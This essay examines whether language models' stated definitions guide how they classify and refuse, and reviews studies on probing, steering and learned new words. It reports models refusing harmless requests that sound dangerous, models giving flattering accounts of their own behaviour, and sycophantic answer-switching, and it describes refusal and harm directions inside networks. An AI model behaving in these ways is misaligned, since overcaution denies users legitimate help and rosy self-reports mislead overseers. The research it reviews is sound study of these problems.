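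Many of the benchmarks developers use come from exams written for people. A student can't do well on a good game theory exam without understanding dominated strategies, because the usual confusions would lead her to wrong answers. A model with a confusion that people don't usually have might still do very well. Its score would predict its results on similar questions, but it wouldn't justify concluding that the model can use the concept correctly in other settings, which is usually what we care about.

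The framework also assumes that what a person says about haiku and how she sorts poems come from one interpretation, because its f covers both definitions and examples. The earlier distinctions put this assumption in doubt, since a model's stated definition and its operative concept might not have a common source.

### The Potemkin experiments

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from three fields: literary techniques such as analogy, game theory concepts such as Pareto optimality, and psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers graded the definitions. The models then did three kinds of task. In classification, the model determined whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it produced an instance that met a constraint, such as a game with a set number of players in which one of them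 has a dominant strategy. In editing, it changed an example to make it fit or not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The examples to classify came from poetry competitions, economics PhD students and 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which behavioural scientists had labelled for biases.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, their average failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

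Random guessing would get half the classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make chance equal 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5 percent of the examples. The other two figures, for generation and editing, are ordinary error rates. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three, which makes the models look better at generation and editing than they were.

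The researchers also checked whether the models were self-consistent. They had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. The table reports all results as plain error rates, and its first three columns cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Disagreed with itself |
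|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 misclassified the researchers' examples about equally often, but GPT-4o contradicted itself on almost a third of its own examples, while R1 did so on one in fifty. We would expect R1's results from a model that consistently uses a concept different from the one it defines. They could also mean that R1 wrote obvious examples that it easily recognised, while the researchers' examples were harder.

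The LessWrong post's best objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and the study didn't measure how many would fail these tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only with examples of failures that they think no one who understood the concept would make. They did try a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that passed it were only modestly more reliable on other questions.

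### Newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these error rates don't describe current systems. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-agreement test to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models themselves named the concept behind each benchmark question, which produced 491 concepts and 3,951 tests. In each test, a model tried to make something with a certain property, then judged whether the result had it.

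On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to produce an example of a concept and then recognise it. They averaged 0.40 when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on that test, with a standard error of 0.16, so it may have done no better than chance. These disagreements weren't mostly luck, since a test gave its usual result 92.3 percent of the time when the researchers ran 200 of the tests five times each.

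A model's self-consistency turned out to be a poor sign of its accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions. This pattern held only between models, and an individual model was no worse on the concepts it applied most consistently.

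The link may reflect leniency more than concepts. It weakened considerably once one test was excluded. In that test, a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and may then approve it. A model that approves most things looks consistent on such a test and would also approve medical advice that leaves out a warning. The researchers say more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to approve.

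*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) used still newer models and a stricter kind of definition. Its puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In one, every row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. The models had to state the rule as a Python program. A program gives a definite result for every grid, so a vague definition can't explain a mismatch. It could with a dictionary definition of misogyny, which leaves room for argument about what counts as contempt.

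The five models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved between 63 and 89 percent of 400 puzzles in the usual format. They passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles. These tests included writing the program and telling valid pairs of grids from invalid ones. Part of the drop is expected because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The researchers also ran most of the models with little reasoning effort to save money.

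They then compared each correct program a model had written with the model's other answers. Right answers agreed with the program 99.1 percent of the time, and wrong answers agreed 21.1 percent of the time. Beger and colleagues read this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The contradictions are real, but the low figure was almost guaranteed, because a wrong answer must disagree with a program that gets the same case right. In the 21.1 percent of cases where they agreed, the program was wrong too. This could happen because a program counted as correct if it passed the few examples in the puzzle.

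They also ran a more informative experiment on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. The model failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when given each of the five tests again, and in 20.2 percent when given a single test five times. So most of its inconsistency appeared even when the kind of question stayed the same, and switching between defining, sorting and making examples added only about five percentage points.

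### Definitions under attack

A definition can also change. Graduate students in philosophy sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another gives a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with 20 concepts, including friend, weed, lying and forgiving. One of the researchers, a philosopher, wrote the opening definitions. In some games Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds, and in others three models from different companies took turns for fifty rounds.

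The definition "a game is an activity done for fun" quickly drew a counterexample, a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. All five human judges (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted the counterexample, as did Opus. For a later definition, the test case was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, but Opus said it is, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

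The judges rated 60 of the models' counterexamples and accepted 32 percent on average, while Opus accepted 60 percent of the same ones. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual judge, Opus accepted the counterexample and the judge rejected it. Still, Opus agreed with the judges' majority verdict on 68 percent of the items, and pairs of judges agreed with each other on 57 to 78 percent, so Opus did not disagree with the group much more than the judges disagreed with each other.

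Over fifty rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy stopped improving after the second round, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48 to 9 percent. Opus gave these ratings and is more generous than people, so the true share of valid counterexamples is probably lower. The models dropped and restored some conditions. In a typical chain, they changed about four times whether an expert must understand principles as well as know a lot. Letting the models see all the earlier rounds made little difference.

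The study has human judges but no human players, so it doesn't show that people would do better over ten rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions over decades, but that is a different exercise. The result about the expert is a problem for the music service. If a model can revise its definition of a word several times in ten rounds without getting closer to the right one, its definition on any one day is weak evidence that it has a fixed meaning for the word.

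### Incoherence, context or lack of skill

When a model's definition of a concept disagrees with its use of that concept, the model may have no single concept, or it may use one concept when defining and another when sorting examples. It may also have the right concept but apply it badly.

GPT-4o's failed poem fits the last description best. The model gave the right definition and judged its own lines correctly, but it couldn't write lines that fit the definition. Many people who know what a sonnet is can't write one either. Failures at generation and editing are therefore weaker evidence about a model's concept than failures at classification.

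Classification takes skill too, even when the definition is simple. Gary Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that educated adults often refuse to call scalene triangles triangles, and that some classify 798 as odd. People make these mistakes without time pressure, even when they can state exactly what makes a number odd. They know the rule but apply it badly, perhaps because 7 and 9 are odd digits, so it would be strange to say they have a second concept of oddness. Their mistakes are also evidence against the claim that anyone who answers a keystone correctly can use the concept.

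Two recent studies find that models can have knowledge and still fail to apply it. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests the same knowledge at three levels, each requiring more application. For three Korean models, the share of failures that came from applying knowledge rather than lacking it rose from 37.3 percent at the lowest level to 76.9 percent at the highest. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in reasoning about other people's minds. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4 percent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 percent of the questions that required it to use them. Extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap, which suggests that some of the ability was already there.

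People may be less coherent than the Potemkin framework allows. In *When intensions do not map onto extensions*, Passanisi (2016) found that individuals were fairly consistent both in how they described a concept and in which cases they included, but people who gave similar descriptions didn't tend to make similar judgements about cases. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 46 models and 142 people questions about everyday scenes. Both groups did well when soup sat on a stove that someone turned on, but often got it wrong when the soup sat on the table. People scored 71 percent overall and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent. A talk abstract, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), takes the opposite view, that the pattern of models' successes and failures is unlike that of any naturally intelligent system. That could be true of the overall pattern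 even if many individual mistakes resemble people's.

The idea that a model uses different concepts in different settings has the least direct evidence. It predicts steady verdicts within each setting and regular differences between settings, like the difference between a school's parent night and the school nurse's form. Mancoridis and Hitzig's stable results on repeated tests fit this. GPT-5.4's results on the ARC puzzles mostly don't, because its answers varied nearly as much when the kind of question stayed the same as when it changed. To decide the matter, a tester would have to find a concept for each setting that fits the model's verdicts there, as the music service did when it tried "explicit", but these studies only count contradictions.

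On this evidence, GPT-5.4 made most of its errors because it applied concepts unreliably, while GPT-4o lacked a stable concept in many cases. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose answers are consistent with each other but differ from the researchers', we'd need to look at the examples to find out why they differ.

### Whether a model's definition guides it

A model's stated definition can be correct without being its manifest concept. A model's definition of misogyny is certainly explicit and public, as Haslanger says manifest concepts are, but it may be the public's concept rather than the model's. Haslanger says the school board's official notion of tardiness is "more often recited than practiced", and a visitor could recite the rule without ever having taken attendance.

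A definition is the model's own only if it guides the model in some way, even if unsuccessfully. Haslanger's manifest concept was misogyny even while she was reacting to explicitness, and she corrected herself when she noticed the mismatch. So we should check whether changing the definition changes the model's verdicts, and whether the model corrects the definition or the verdict when it notices a mismatch.

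In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) looked for something close to the first sign. He asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then gave them such requests in fresh conversations. GPT-4.1's behaviour matched its stated rules 55 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1's 29 percent and Llama 3.3's 25 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini's matched 80 percent of the time, though it gave no rule clear enough to test for 13 of the 45 categories. DeepSeek and Llama both claimed to refuse without exception in over 70 percent of categories, but DeepSeek refused 87 percent of harmless requests that looked dangerous and Llama refused 30 percent. The two models applied the concept "harmful" very differently despite stating similar policies.

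The exact scores are somewhat uncertain. Many responses were classified using a list of 48 refusal phrases, so a refusal worded differently could be counted as compliance. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the unclear cases, although it was also one of the models being tested.

A model's description of itself may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had models predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the newest in any of these studies. The correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Their actual behaviour correlated more strongly with their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and with other models' predictions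 about themselves (0.35). Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. The models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

These are predictions about behaviour, but the same thing probably happens with definitions. A model asked what "misogynistic" means can repeat what people generally say, which is usually right but gives no information about that model. The models in the Potemkin study gave correct definitions nearly every time but often reached wrong verdicts, so a tester couldn't have told from the definitions which model would do worst.

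All of these studies put the definition and the verdict in separate conversations, or at least in separate prompts, so the model could rely only on what it had learned in training when it gave its verdict. Putting the relevant statement in the prompt can help. In *KLEAR*, supplying the necessary knowledge raised accuracy at the middle level to between 83.3 and 100 percent for seven of the eight models, but some models still scored below two-thirds at the hardest level.

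The music service could use this by having the model write its definition at the top of each conversation and classify the songs underneath. The service could then edit the definition, for example to exclude contempt aimed at a single woman, and check whether the model's classifications of songs with that kind of contempt change to match. If they do, the definition is guiding the model in that conversation, and "manifest concept" is a fair name for it. If they don't, the definition isn't affecting the classifications, much as Qwen's written steps had little to do with its sums.

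## What a model represents and what its decisions use

Editing a definition and checking whether the verdicts change tests the music service's model from the outside. Anyone with a copy of the network can also examine how it gets from a song to a verdict. They might find that the model internally distinguishes misogynistic songs from others well but still flags songs for being explicit. Its verdicts would look just like those of a model that had never learned what misogyny is, but its developers would have a different problem to fix.

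Each layer of a language model computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word of a text. An internal representation is a pattern in these numbers that carries information about the text. To find one, researchers usually compare the activations for texts that involve a concept with the activations for texts that don't. They then alter the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently.

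### From examples to a direction

The work starts with two sets of texts that should differ only in the concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) made these sets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two new sentences with the same structure as each one, one that involved the concept and one that didn't. For example, a line in which Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something became one in which Jake aims for a million followers and another in which Sarah needs her followers to see something. GPT-4o then labelled the new sentences afresh, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels differed.

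Matching the sentences this closely removes many accidental clues, but the labels still come from GPT-4o. The researchers refined its instructions until it agreed with people on more than 90 percent of a hand-labelled sample, but a detector trained on the full set may learn its remaining mistakes. The music service would have a much worse problem if it used its ordinary workload, in which nearly all the misogynistic songs are also explicit, because anything it found inside the network could correspond to either concept.

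Next, researchers run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer, often for the last word of each text. If μ₁ is the average for the texts with the concept and μ₀ is the average for those without it, the mean difference is:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This is a list with one number for each activation. We can think of it as a direction from one group of texts to the other.

A probe scores a new text by multiplying each activation by the matching number in a direction w and adding up the results. A high score suggests that the concept is present. The mean difference can serve as w, but another direction often works better. Suppose a network had only two activations, A and B, and misogynistic songs averaged 2 points higher than other songs on A and 1 point higher on B. Within each group, A has a standard deviation of 4 and B has a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean difference is (2,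 1), which relies mostly on the noisy A. The best probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.125, 4), so it relies almost entirely on B. If A and B vary independently and follow bell curves within each group, a random misogynistic song will outscore a random other song 67 percent of the time with the mean difference and 93 percent of the time with the best probe.

This doesn't show which activation the model's verdicts depend on, so researchers intervene while the model is running. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction to the activations and check whether the answers change. If the imaginary network bases its verdicts on A, steering it along the best probe's direction will barely change them, even though that probe detects misogyny very well.

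Real networks behave somewhat like this. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a series of directions ranging from close to the best probe to the mean difference. Stronger steering affects more than the intended concept, so they compared directions only at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

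The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

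### What probes and interventions can show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the labels. Researchers need to check even this, because a probe can learn a task from its own training examples. They retrain the probe on shuffled labels or scrambled texts, and its accuracy should fall sharply. They also use smaller probes, which can learn less by themselves, and Abdelwahab and colleagues still got good accuracy with fewer than 80 parameters.

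These checks don't show which feature the probe detects. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on true and false sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from the fourth layer onwards classified these sentences almost perfectly. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored almost all true sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. They detected something that goes with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones, such as whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. A researcher who had tested only layer 7 on plain sentences would have wrongly called the direction "truth", much as a tester with too few disputed songs would be wrong about "misogynistic".

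Even a direction that tracks truth may not affect the model's answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to a science question, right or wrong, because a user who claims expertise prefers another. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the network may still have a general representation of truth. Steering along the general directions made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that the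 general directions may play no causal part in making the model's answers truthful.

Post-training also changes what a probe finds. Probes trained on four of the other kinds of truth ranked sycophantic lies correctly 74 percent of the time in the version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama that had only learned to predict text, and 62 percent of the time in the chat version.

Interventions are better evidence of what a model uses, but they need controls too. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown", the models declined more of the questions they had been getting wrong with low confidence, an increase of 18 to 44 percentage points. Steering in a random direction with the same side effects produced an increase of only 1 to 9 points, so most of the change came from the "unknown" direction. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the behaviour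 may depend on the same concept in another layer, or in a form that adding one direction doesn't affect.

#### Features without a list of concepts

Probes, like the lyrics test, can only test for a concept that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature corresponds to. If the lyrics model were reacting to swear words, this method might show it even if nobody had thought to check.

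*Position* (2025), which argues for using these networks to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that the usual structural measures help diagnose training but don't directly test whether features match meaningful concepts. It describes interventions on the features as a complementary test.

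Only a fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it, which makes it hard to treat any one of them as a concept the model has. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes another way to extract features that gives more consistent results across training runs. On 113 yes-or-no language tasks, probes that used only the method's one or five most informative features did about as well as the strongest sparse autoencoders. The added consistency is an improvement, but a method could consistently find features that the model doesn't use in its decisions.

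Finding that a model represents a concept doesn't show that the concept is operative, but it can help a tester choose between two candidates that fit the model's verdicts equally well. If changing an "explicit" direction in the lyrics model changed its flags, and changing a "misogynistic" direction didn't, the tester would have a reason to prefer "explicit" without finding more disputed songs.

### Harm, refusal and moral judgment

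Chat models refuse requests that their developers consider harmful, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that refusal does not always follow the model's concept of harm. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill the lights in a room.

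"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compares a model's activations at the end of the user's request with its activations at the last formatting marker before the reply. At the end of the request, the activations for harmless requests that the model later refused mostly resembled those for other harmless requests. By the last marker, they resembled those for harmful requests that the model refuses. So the model seems to represent the request as harmless and then refuse it anyway.

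Zhao and colleagues also tried steering. They took a harmless request and added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model would normally say no. The model tended to say yes when they pushed its activations along the harm direction, but still tended to say no when they pushed them along the refusal direction. Pushing towards refusal therefore made the model decline without changing its judgment of whether the request was harmful.

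A similar steering test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) had mixed results. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33 percent of the replies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. It flipped none of Llama's replies in a stricter version of the test, which matched the size of the push and compared it with a random one. The main part of the study examines whether refusal also depends on a model's broader moral representations, the ones that help it judge an action right or wrong.

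#### Where the two directions come from

The study covers four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. OLMo matters most because its developer, Ai2, released copies of the model from many points in training, so researchers can see when a representation appears.

For the moral representation, Reblitz-Richardson took three collections of texts, on everyday actions, fables and commonsense ethics, and computed a direction for each from the mean difference between its moral and neutral examples. In one illustrative pair, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the moral example, and slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light to change in the neutral one. The three directions were clearly different, and together they define what the study calls the moral subspace.

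The study compares directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. OLMo's moral subspace had a cosine of 0.869 with its fully trained form after 1,000 steps of pretraining, the stage in which the model only learns to predict text, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, an early part of post-training, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change it.

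Reblitz-Richardson calls this "moral comprehension", which seems too strong a term for a test that separates moral sentences from neutral ones. A probe could do that with perfect accuracy at every stage of training the study examined, so the task may be easy. Still, the result shows that the distinction was in the network long before anyone trained the model to refuse.

The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. The pretrained OLMo already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, but the direction separating them had a cosine of only 0.155 with the eventual refusal direction. This was about twice what chance would produce, and it hardly changed over the last part of pretraining. Post-training seems to have created most of the refusal direction.

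Reblitz-Richardson then compared the refusal direction with a moral judgment direction at the point where the model is about to reply. The judgment direction is the mean difference in activations between cases where the model goes on to approve of something and cases where it goes on to disapprove. In OLMo, the cosine between the two directions was 0.10. The activations at that point vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions often look alike, and a cosine has to exceed about 0.41 to stand out from chance. The cosines for Llama (0.08 against a threshold of 0.51) and Qwen (0.32 against 0.42) were also too low to stand out, though Qwen's margin is thin and depends on how the activations are scaled. These results show no detectable link between the directions, but they don't rule out that refusal makes some use of moral content earlier in the network.

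#### The patching test

To settle that for OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, on 42 pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral verdicts. A typical pair might ask for help embezzling from an employer and help managing the employer's money honestly. Copying activations between the two runs moves the model along both the refusal and judgment directions. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations within a limited number of moral directions and measured how much of each movement remained.

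| Moral directions included | Share of the effect on judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

As the test included more moral directions, the effect on moral judgment kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter of its full size. The other three-quarters came from outside the moral directions. Copying only the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests produced 33 percent of the full effect on refusal, so the wider set of moral directions added nothing. Random directions had almost no effect on moral judgment or refusal.

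This evidence suggests that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm, while its moral judgments draw on much more. That would fit its behaviour on a series of similarly worded requests, ranging from setting a monthly budget to laundering money. OLMo refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests, as we'd expect if it responded more to how harmful a request sounds than to what the user intends.

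The result is less certain than it looks in the table. Reblitz-Richardson estimates the difference between judgment and refusal at 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −7 to 39, which includes zero. A first batch of 23 pairs and a second of 19 produced similar curves, which gives the result some support. The test also measured movement along internal directions instead of counting refusals, partly because OLMo rarely refuses.

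This finding covers only one model, and the results for the others don't all match it. In Llama, moral directions accounted for 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone accounted for 59 percent of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral content. Qwen's depend on more than the harm signal, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. For GPT-OSS, the study only compared directions and did no patching. The refusal direction was much closer to the harm direction than to the rest of the moral subspace, but this is only a correlation.

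Two chat models of similar size seem to base the same kind of decision on different things, so developers can't assume that a model's refusals depend on everything it represents about right and wrong, or that they don't. What a refusal should depend on is a separate question for later.

### What to call a direction

Researchers label directions with ordinary words such as "harm", "truth" and "moral", and we've already seen a "truth" direction that got negated sentences backwards. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that these labels mislead us. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI reported in 2017. Its activation matched human ratings of whether a text was positive or negative reasonably well, so the name seemed fair. They would call what it tracks sentiment_M, with M for "machine", to remind researchers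 that this is a machine concept that overlaps with ours and differs in ways they have yet to discover.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it presumably recognised some pattern on the board that people had no name for. Other researchers later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn concepts that are alien to them. Hewitt and colleagues also worry about confirmation bias, since researchers like finding human ideas in machines and a familiar label makes it easier to believe they have.

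One objection to coining words for machine concepts is that we can already describe any such concept in a sentence or a paragraph. Those who favor new words agree that this may be possible but say it would be cumbersome, as if we had to explain what a house is each time we mentioned one. A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Haslanger's distinction between concepts and conceptions suggests a stronger objection. A vet and a dog owner believe different things about dogs but don't need two words, because they pick out the same animals. The sentiment neuron would need its own word only if it systematically picked out different texts from those we call positive. A poor match with human ratings wouldn't be enough, because we could still say that the neuron tracks sentiment and sometimes makes mistakes, as we do with the person who calls a cow a horse in the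 dark. The early-layer truth direction meets this condition, since its errors on negated sentences are regular and have an explanation.

A new word can also mislead us by suggesting that the thing it names is fixed. The features that sparse autoencoders find can change with retraining, and truth directions change from layer to layer.

### Whether the concepts will converge

Hewitt and colleagues discuss another objection, that the problem will solve itself as models grow and the remaining differences vanish, since models have already gone from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing good poetry and code. They reply that small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's answer, for reasons nobody can follow. They also expect the gap to widen once machines are better than people at a task, because we don't yet know how to do what such a machine does.

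The evidence on everyday concepts favours the objection. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings were close to people's for qualities such as emotion, but less close for the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the researchers linked to its training on images.

The reverse dictionary study described earlier, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, also examined the model's activations. The researchers gave a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters a description of an object and recorded the activations from which it would produce the word. From these activations alone, they could sort objects into categories such as animals and food with about 91 percent accuracy. They could also predict how people rate objects on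 particular features, such as the speed of different animals. The predictions correlated strongly with people's ratings for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature, though they were poor for ratings of clothes by age.

In another test, people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's activations predicted their choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing and 43 percent for an older method of representing words. Because people disagree with one another, the highest possible score was about 68 percent. The predictions were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture. The researchers compare this with earlier findings that people blind from birth differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour.

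The activations also helped predict brain scans of people looking at pictures of the objects. They helped most in regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places, and less in regions that handle early visual processing.

Among 67 language models, those that did well on the reverse dictionary represented the relations between concepts in similar ways, while those that did badly differed from one another. We would expect this if models converged as they improved. But the study covers mostly everyday objects, and Hewitt and colleagues' best cases come from games in which machines beat people, so both conclusions could be true of their own examples.

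This kind of resemblance also wouldn't show where a concept's boundary lies. Most of the tests measure how similar a model finds two things, and a model could rate "misogynistic" and "explicit" as similar, as people might, and still use the wrong one to sort songs. The researchers note that language models work one piece of a word at a time, and "do not necessarily draw on these representations" when they write ordinary text. The concept that a reverse dictionary brings out may therefore play little part in the model's other decisions.

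### Teaching a model new words

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a way to give a model a new word without changing anything else about it. A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method adds a new entry, puts it into ordinary prompts and collects pairs of replies, one that shows the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new embedding until the model favours the right replies:

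min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here E_w is the embedding of the new word, x is a prompt that contains it, y_c is the preferred reply and y_r is the rejected one. The function L is large when the model doesn't favour y_c over y_r. Only E_w changes, so a user who leaves the word out gets exactly the original model.

Researchers tested new words on Google's Gemma. One word taught the model to respect a minimum length. Gemma never met the length limits in the test without this word, but many more of its replies did when the word was used. Another word stood for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it mostly said 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 percent chance of guessing the right number within 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

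The researchers trained a third word to help people understand one of Gemma's concepts. They had Gemma score its own replies and trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so that it would stand for what Gemma considers good. When asked for an "extremely" good reply in this sense, Gemma wrote replies to which it later gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When asked for an "extremely not" good one, it wrote replies that averaged 3.2, and it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, although the training had not included the negative phrase. These results only show that the word works on Gemma. A person still has to work out Gemma's standard from the replies.

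Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, also asked the model what its new words meant. In a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, they trained words for seven kinds of reply, including flattering, wrong and single-sentence replies. On average, using one of these words moved the model 92 percent of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

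The training contained no definitions, but Gemma could often produce them. For example, it described replies of the "wrong answer" kind as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check these descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma still behaved the same way. This is close to the test suggested earlier for whether a model's definition guides it. Full descriptions recovered 83 percent of the change in behaviour on average, and single-word synonyms recovered 25 percent.

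Some of the synonyms were odd. Gemma offered "lack" for a word that meant a one-sentence reply. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but a person might also guess that "a lack answer" means a brief one, so it may be less specific to machines than the name suggests.

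In a smaller study, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B one word for short replies and another for replies suited to children. The second word behaved like a point on a scale. The model wrote more technically when asked for the opposite of a reply suited to children than when asked for one that merely wasn't for children.

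The children's word produced 69 percent of the intended change in style when used alone, but only 23 percent when Park and colleagues added the word for short replies. This counts against the hope that new words will combine as freely as "house" and "boat", although Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained several words together. Mistral also used made-up terms, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", to describe its children's word. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to repeat the new word.

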